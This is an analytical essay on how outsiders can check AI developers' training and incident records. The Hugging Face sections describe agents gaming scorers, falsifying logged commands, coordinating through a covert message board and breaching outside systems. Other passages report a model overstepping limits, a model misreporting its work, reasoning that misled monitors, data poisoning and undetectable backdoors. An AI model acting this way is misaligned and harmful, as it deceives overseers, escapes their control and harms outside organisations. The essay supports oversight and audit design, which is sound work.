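OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop what became the Hugging Face attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them download from. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

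On July 5, after heavy use by agents had caused the store to fail, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

The three warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before that break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the warnings could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time.

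An auditor who checked the June 27 alert would have found a prompt investigation that identified the right test and the right behaviour. The file could have passed if the auditor was checking only whether staff had followed up the alert. To judge the response, the auditor would also have needed to know who decided to let the run continue and why.

### Finding six runs among 141,006

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had breached an organisation, four of them involving the same target. Small random samples would have exposed the grader error at Anthropic, but they are very unlikely to catch events this rare. An auditor who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

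Developers therefore have to search with software, which can only find records in the files it covers. To finish quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent search its files, and the agent missed a set of logged transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which included the January break-in, in August while putting together transcripts for METR, an outside examiner.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small number. If a search finds all n incidents in a test, the lowest true detection rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

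lowest detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 4 this is about 47%. The scan could therefore have missed around half of all such incidents and still had a reasonable chance of finding all four. Even this calculation assumes that the four were typical and that nobody had adjusted the search to find them.

Anthropic published the result of the scan on September 9, before anyone had discovered the false police tip. Its statement about severity may still have been correct, since the company considers the behaviour in its October report significantly less severe than the break-ins. But the Philadelphia police would have wanted to know about a false murder tip however severe Anthropic considered it. An incident report should therefore state which kinds of events, including minor ones, the search could have found.

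### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face, and a 91-page independent report appeared the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist wrote the independent report after spending six days working at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

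The investigators worked mainly from two records. One was a copy of the part of the package store that had served as the main board. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of some 6,000 larger files, and about 63,000 were separate messages. The other was about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the original reasoning. By tracing a message to the agent that wrote it, they could read what it had written in its reasoning at the time.

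This showed how the attack grew. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by permitted means, so they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. One agent started the board by asking for help, and another later assigned work to hundreds of others. When an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, agents dropped other projects and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this stage soon took part.

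Wijk and colleagues also used the two records to test how complete their collection of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it because many had small gaps. Some gaps arose when an agent's software environment was restarted.

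This test cannot reveal agents that never wrote on the main board. The agents also left messages elsewhere in the package store and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the store. Wijk and colleagues thought this plausible but did not check it carefully.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would tend to leave out agents that read the board but did not attack. The investigators returned in mid-August to work with a fuller set, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for any agent that had used the board (METR 2026). They revised and expanded their report after each return visit.

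The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's work but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. A log that recorded the time of every action would have made the estimates unnecessary and the order of events more certain.

Hugging Face produced its own reconstruction from logs on a computing service that an agent had used. It counted about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, and concluded that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, think the main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked. Both think the agents were trying to cheat, but logs of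 actions alone were a poor guide to exactly how.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI had responded well. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not confirm it.

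The investigators also had to trust AI agents with much of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them.

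### Records that agents write or alter

An agent writes its own reasoning, messages and progress reports, while the software around it normally records the commands it runs and their results. Investigators therefore tend to trust the software's part of a transcript more, but in the Hugging Face case, agents learned to falsify the recorded commands and results.

The agents discovered a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain such substitutions. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found only substitutions that were small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. They also saw agents try to delete or edit messages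 on the board, though never successfully.

OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors receive a different log from the one the investigators received. An examiner would want to compare the two logs, because their differences would show what else the agents had altered.

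The agents were much less inclined to alter their reasoning, and often described their cheating in it. Such an admission is strong evidence, since an agent that followed the rules would have little reason to write one. An excuse is weaker evidence because it could appear whether or not it was what actually led to the action.

In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a harmful software package on a real public site, and 15 real systems installed the package. Anthropic accepted this explanation in its July report. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

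By then Anthropic had tested the explanation. Researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to judge them real.

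The model's explanation also caused automated monitors to miss this incident. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents, but the reasoning in this one led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor for harmful actions should therefore also assess the commands and their results without the agent's commentary.

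Instructions are no better as evidence of what a system did. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. A record of the instruction would correctly show what Anthropic had asked for, but someone who read only that record would conclude that no form was sent. The false police tip was itself a record written by the agent, and in it the model claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene.

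### Logs, alerts, drills and deadlines

The altered transcripts suggest that the program recording an agent's commands should run on a machine the agent cannot enter, and copy each entry elsewhere immediately. A restart would then erase less, and an agent that took over its own environment could not rewrite the entries already copied. A hash chain would not solve this problem, because it would preserve a false entry such as "SPOOFTEST" along with the true ones.

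Developers also need a second record made by different equipment. For example, a network's log of an agent's requests could reveal gaps in the agent's transcript, just as a computing bill can reveal gaps in a training log. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack in a similar way, when credentials and a storage account from its own investigation matched those from Hugging Face's investigation.

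An alert should go to a named person with the authority to stop the run. For example, a rule could require any test to stop within an hour of an alert that agents had left their permitted environment, unless that person recorded a reason to continue. Under such a rule, that person would have had to justify letting ExploitGym continue on June 27. They might still have made the same mistake, but reviewers could have challenged the reason on July 5, before the tests resumed.

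Developers have begun to replay past incidents through their monitoring tools. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked its three main break-ins, and that a different safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them. In October the company said its newest detection and blocking tools had stopped every reported case in testing, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI reports that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

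These results are encouraging but limited. By the formula above, blocking all three incidents is consistent with a true rate as low as 37%, and a tool designed after an incident should be able to block it. A developer would need 59 successes out of 59, on independent and representative cases, to show a rate of at least 95%. Replays also test only the software, but on June 27 the software raised the alert and people let the run continue.

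A drill with planted events would test whether the logs are complete and whether staff read them in time. A separate team could insert an invented transcript into the live monitoring system, in which an agent submits a form to a government website. The team would then time how long staff take to notice it, stop the run and draft a notice to the agency. The on-call staff should not know the date of the drill. Some drills should use faint signals like those of May and June, because the developer would learn little from an obvious attack about the warnings it is most likely to ignore. The team could deposit a sealed list of the planted events beforehand so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

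Deadlines for notifying victims would help less than the public anger over the police tip suggests. An FTC official responded that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. If developers had to notify victims within three days of discovery, the Hugging Face notice and those of July 27 would have met the limit. The notice to the Philadelphia police would have arrived six days sooner, but the 72 days before discovery would not have changed. Developers should therefore also report the time from event to discovery, for both drills and real incidents.

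### Cost, privacy and the number of alerts

The most serious practical objection is the number of alerts. At one minute each, a person working full-time would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's scan. Only AI reviewers can realistically read that many, despite their errors. People can then check the most serious cases and a random sample of those the AI reviewers dismissed. When monitoring happens during training, a model could also learn to evade it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company modified a classifier for training environments to avoid giving the model a reason to do so.

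A developer that cannot read the logs in time can instead remove the opportunity for harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. Cutting access takes less work than watching every request, but it makes some tests less realistic. After an OpenAI incident that also involved Irregular, a source told Axios that the test environment had internet access to give evaluators a realistic picture of what the models could do.

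The $400,000 of computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation is a small amount for a frontier developer, but it excludes staff time, and most incidents would not justify so much analysis. Storing the logs probably costs less than having models read them all.

Privacy is a weaker objection to logging internal tests, where most of these incidents happened, because the tests need not contain customers' conversations. In commercial use, a log of an agent's every action may include private messages, medical details or trade secrets. For most customers, a developer could keep only the commands and their destinations, and delete those too after a set period. How long that period should be depends on how quickly the developer finds incidents. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, it could still have found the false police tip, but it would have deleted the record of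 the January break-in months before anyone looked for it.

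## Does a controlled process show that the model is safe?

Suppose a developer's records pass every check described so far: the grader logs are complete, re-run stretches of training match the saved weights, the model in use has the same fingerprint as the one testers examined, and staff read every serious alert within minutes. An outsider could then be nearly certain that the developer built and ran the model as claimed. But whether a model built this way is safe also depends on how well anyone understands what each training step does to the model's behaviour.

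### A cooking temperature and a training rule

The 165 °F limit for poultry works because scientists know the hazard in advance, a technician can count the surviving bacteria, and the temperature needed to kill bacteria will be about the same in next month's chicken as in this month's.

A comparable limit for training might be that no more than 0.1% of high-scoring attempts contain a reward hack. To validate it, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different shares of rewarded hacks, say 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and measure how often each model later did something harmful. They would also need evidence that the limit held for the next model, which might learn something different from the same rewards. No known numerical limit, on this or any other part of training, guarantees that a frontier model will behave as intended. A developer can record that it stayed below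 0.1%, but nobody can convert that figure into a rate of harm.

The developers' own safety frameworks have the same gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for pairs of thresholds that would work much like a critical limit, so that once a model's capabilities reach one value, its safeguards must reach another. No developer scored above 10% for stating measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around a model's refusals. None fully justified its pairs of thresholds as enough to keep the remaining risk at a level it had said it would accept. A developer could therefore prove that it had followed its framework exactly, and an outsider still couldn't tell how much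 risk was left.

### Training data that looks harmless

An auditor who reads training data can miss a hazard because it may not be visible in the text, as Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed one model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They trained a second model on 10,000 of these sequences. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

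An auditor could read all 10,000 sequences and find nothing about owls, so a larger sample would not help. Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences could pass on a tendency to give harmful answers as well as a harmless preference for owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when the models do share a base model, a small enough training step on anything the first model writes moves the second model towards the first. The useful information in a data record is therefore which model wrote the data and how that model was trained, which someone could check even if the data revealed nothing.

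Malicious documents pose a different sampling problem, because an auditor might recognise one but is unlikely to come across it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to affect models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the counts work out as follows:

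| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents | 12 million | 260 million |
| Poisoned share | 1 in 48,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one | about 144,000 | about 3.1 million |

An auditor has more to check as the dataset grows, but an attacker doesn't need to plant more documents. The experiments only covered models of up to 13 billion weights and a simple, low-stakes behaviour, so they don't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a frontier model do something dangerous. But the result undermines the common reassurance that a very large dataset dilutes a few bad documents until they no longer matter, so a model could be compromised even if its data log is 99.9999% clean.

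### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Even an examiner with unlimited access to the model may be unable to detect some hazards. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about a dishonest builder who plants a backdoor.

The first theorem concerns testers who can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The builder can plant a backdoor that changes the model's behavior only when an input carries a hidden digital signature, which requires a secret key to produce. Without the key, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet security. Someone who examined the inside of the model might still notice the part that checks for signatures.

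The other theorem applies even to examiners who have the complete model and its training data, but only for certain simple types of model that rely on fixed random numbers. The builder trains the model correctly on clean data and cheats only in choosing those numbers, which look random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard, as cryptographers believe it is. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove an equivalent result for examiners who can see inside a large language model, and their theorems are not evidence that such backdoors arise by accident.

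Within those limits, the second theorem is a problem for process records as well as for tests. An auditor who re-ran the training from the recorded random numbers would get a perfect match. A check that the starting numbers look like a fresh random draw, as in proof-of-learning, would pass too. A control on where the random numbers come from would help. If the developer and an outsider generated them jointly before training, the developer could not choose them, and a record of that procedure would provide evidence unavailable from any test of the finished model.

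### The reward that spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a behaviour that the company's records could explain but that nobody had used them to predict. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits, including mentions of goblins, because a safety researcher had noticed a few. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

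The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, making the word about 78 times as common per response under that personality as elsewhere. Staff then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for being nerdy tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

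OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was told to be nerdy, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of the examples came from earlier outputs that already contained goblins. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 never came with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

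A reviewer who had read the reward's instructions before training would have seen a request for playful language and probably approved it. The scores that favoured goblins were already in the data, but nobody had a reason to sort them by that word. Once staff did, they could use the records to find the cause and remove it. That is a good reason to keep such records, but little reason to think reviewers can infer a model's behaviour from them in advance. Goblins were also easy to trace because anyone can count a word. If a reward had instead made a model slightly more willing to mislead users about unfinished work, staff would have had no single word to search for, and fewer users would have noticed.

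### When a model recognises a test

Outsiders cannot rely on testing the model alone either, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, much as Volkswagen's software did. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. More capable models have appeared since. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further work.

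Recognition can destroy the value of a clean result. Imagine a dangerous model that misbehaves in 5% of tasks it believes are real, and never in tasks it recognises as tests. Testers give it 100 tasks:

- If it recognises none of them, the chance of a clean result is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A safe model would always pass, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is about 170.
- If it recognises 95% of them, it misbehaves in only 0.25% of the tasks. The chance of a clean result is 0.9975^100, or about 78%, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

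Evidence about training doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in the same way. If a grader log shows that nobody rewarded the model for hiding its intentions, the log is just as informative whether or not the model can recognise a test. Process evidence therefore becomes more valuable relative to tests as models get better at recognising them. A process record with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds very little beside a test with a ratio of 170 and is more informative than a test with a ratio of 1.3, but it only doubles the odds in either case.

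Bad test results are still informative, because a dangerous model that usually hides in tests has little reason to look worse than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Outsiders don't know how the training of the two models differed, but OpenAI's process evidently did not ensure that the newer one would be at least as well aligned, and it took a test of the model to find this out.

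### What aviation infers from process

Aviation regulators have long accepted process evidence because they cannot test software enough to show that it is sufficiently reliable. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, their target is a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could show that software fails so rarely.

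DO-178C, the guidance that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, sets objectives for how engineers develop and check it. Software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) has to meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects (Level D) has to meet 26. At Level A, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find code that no requirement calls for and either justify or remove it. People other than the original developers have to carry out many of the checks.

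The guidance doesn't convert any of this into a failure rate. A regulator who accepts Level A software concludes that its developers took enough care given that a failure could be catastrophic, not that the software will fail once in a billion hours.

Even this modest inference is disputed. Supporters point to decades of airline flights with very few accidents caused by coding errors, but backup systems, cautious designs and experienced engineers could also explain this record. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council argued that following a process is not enough and that developers should give direct evidence for the properties they claim. Michael Holloway of NASA set out to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C, because the guidance lists objectives without explaining why meeting them is sufficient.

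The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a controlled process does not guarantee safe software. The flight-control software involved in its two fatal crashes broadly did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous because they let the software push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. DO-178C accepts the safety requirements set by the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft, so perfect compliance would not have corrected them.

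Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to build the safety argument throughout development, as aerospace engineers do. They note that a test such as a bird strike on a propeller is only one step among many. Building the argument this way works in aerospace because engineers know which decisions reduce which dangers.

AI developers mostly lack that knowledge. An aircraft engineer can point to the lines of code that lower the landing gear and to the requirement behind them, but nobody can point to the weights that implement "do not deceive the user" and show that no other weights counteract them. Even a developer that documented its training as thoroughly as Level A software would still lack the link between requirement and product, on which aviation's inference mostly depends.

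### Joining both kinds of evidence in a safety case

A safety case states such links openly so that others can challenge them. It starts with a claim that a system is safe for a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives an argument and evidence for each. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

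According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models usually rely on one of three arguments: the model can't cause the harm, safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. The invented example below uses the second argument to support the claim that an AI agent working inside a company will not sabotage research without being noticed.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
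|---|---|---|
| The monitor notices sabotage when the agent's reasoning mentions it | Tests with planted sabotage (product) | Real sabotage may look different |
| The agent has not learned to leave sabotage out of its reasoning | Grader logs from training (process) | Rewards for final answers may have had the same effect |
| Staff stop the agent before it does serious damage | Timed drills (process) | Staff may receive too many alerts on a normal day |

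The process evidence in the second row affects how much anyone should trust the test in the first. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of sabotage if the reasoning is honest, but only 40% if the agent has learned to leave things out. Someone who is 80% confident that the reasoning is honest should expect the monitor to catch 84% of sabotage:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

If the grader logs raise that confidence to 97%, the expected figure rises to about 93%. The logs support an assumption about training that the test depends on, though they provide no direct evidence about sabotage. A safety case is useful largely because it requires the developer to write that assumption down.

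Even a good safety case falls well short of proof. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It hoped instead for a checkable argument that would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It also expected that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and excessive length was one of the symptoms of paper safety identified after the Nimrod disaster.

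### What critics say about safety cases for AI

Some critics think the safety case format itself encourages bad reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases harm how people weigh evidence, and that developers should concentrate on collecting it. Bowen and colleagues object that, under this approach, a developer can stop testing once it has a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Bowen's group has misread British military practice, which requires people to keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service. They have more sympathy with Greenblatt, because they also think that AI researchers often build the argument too late, but they conclude that developers should gather evidence about risks throughout development and put it into the safety case.

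They also find gaps in the arguments. One published template claims that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. If a model fails a set of hacking exercises, someone still has to explain why a determined attacker with better tools and more time would fail with it too. Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals for a separate safety case for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at another. The goblins are a small example, since a reward for one personality affected the fine-tuning data of a later model.

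These criticisms are about how people use safety cases. They don't settle whether anyone could build a sound one for a frontier model. Stelling and colleagues found little sign of progress when they scored the frameworks in 2025. They looked for "assurance processes", which are ways to produce positive evidence of safety when containment and safeguards against misuse are not enough. For loss-of-control risks, the median score was 6%, the lowest for any area of risk treatment, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. No developer gave evidence that its assurance processes met its own thresholds, and ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions those processes depended on.

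The scores measure what developers wrote down, so a company with good internal methods and a vague framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the subjective judgment involved in scoring. They work at SaferAI, which developed the risk-management framework they used as a benchmark. A low score is still informative to outsiders, who can rely only on what a developer discloses.

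### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because AI systems may develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

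The documentation would cover training data and graders, the sandboxes that confine the model, and live monitoring. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member would write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the documentation was accurate. If someone found a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the developer would immediately carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers would rerun parts of the training with selected changes to find out what caused the behaviour.

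The written dissent is the most valuable of these ideas, because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. The Nimrod team had nobody in that role, or at least nobody who changed the outcome. Repeating training with changes measures how a particular reward or dataset affects behaviour, so it could in time provide the kind of evidence that food plants already have. A single experiment after an incident would not validate a limit, but many experiments across several models might show which training steps matter most.

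thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that completing all of it would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is enumeration: if developers list the risks and deal with each in turn, the argument fails when the list is incomplete. He would also count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That would give developers more evidence about what their training had produced, because they would not have to wait for an attempt to succeed.

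By November 18, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that during research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore does not conclude from a careful training process that the model is safe to leave unconfined. For now, its safety case depends more on these external safeguards, which outsiders can at least check with attempted escapes and timed drills.

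A later proposal by OpenAI, reported on December 1, would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The company suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the first one depend on how well people can monitor the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Developers could use perplexity to determine when they need a safety case, but not whether the model is safe.

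## What makes developers record the truth?

An engineer might discover, a week before a launch, that a grader has been reading the model's reasoning. If she reports it, the company may have to postpone the launch, correct its system card and explain itself to customers. If she fixes the code and says nothing, probably nobody outside the company will ever know. Her choice depends partly on her conscience and partly on the consequences for her and her employer. Some of the best evidence on how to change those consequences comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

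### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors visited each plant three times a year to measure what it released into the air and water. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as food plants often did. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report.

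In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

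The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The research team assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit |
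| Checks on the readings | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. The auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

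Under the usual system, about 56% of the repeat readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but auditors reported a pass rate 29 percentage points higher. The experimental system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for plants under the experimental one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms signing up.

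The results also show how much a passing report was worth as evidence. Assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Under the usual system, 44.3% of readings were over the limit, and auditors passed 28.8 of those 44.3 percentage points, or 65%. Under the experimental system, they passed about 5.4 of 38.5 points, or 14%. The likelihood ratio of a passing report is therefore:

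- usual system: 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5
- experimental system: 1 / 0.14 ≈ 7

The form was the same under both systems, and sometimes so was the audit firm.

Plants in the experimental group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

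The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed plants' behavior where the regulator was likely to act on a reported violation.

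### Which change deserves the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. A central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and so would random assignment if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at the experimental plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at a plant under the usual system also became more accurate at such plants, so the repeat checks probably helped too.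 Extra income alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money and still reported less accurately for plants that paid them directly.

A government that copied only the fixed fee or only the random assignment could not cite this experiment as evidence that its reform would work. Even the full set of changes might be less effective over a longer period, for instance if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

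The package also did nothing about missing reports. Each year, roughly 30% of the plants in the sample submitted no audit. Some were exempt or had closed, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the usual system, especially dirty plants tended not to submit one. A regulator that punishes bad reports more reliably than missing ones will get fewer reports from the dirtiest plants.

### When a false record pays

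An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying

In Gujarat, travelling to a plant and sampling properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings. If 20% of readings are checked again, and every repeat check exposes an invented reading, the penalty has to exceed 26,000 / 0.20, or 130,000 rupees, to deter this. That is almost three times the fee for the audit, so withholding the fee would not be enough, but a lower rate on all of the auditor's work or the loss of certification might be. Repeating 40% of readings instead of 20% would halve the penalty required.

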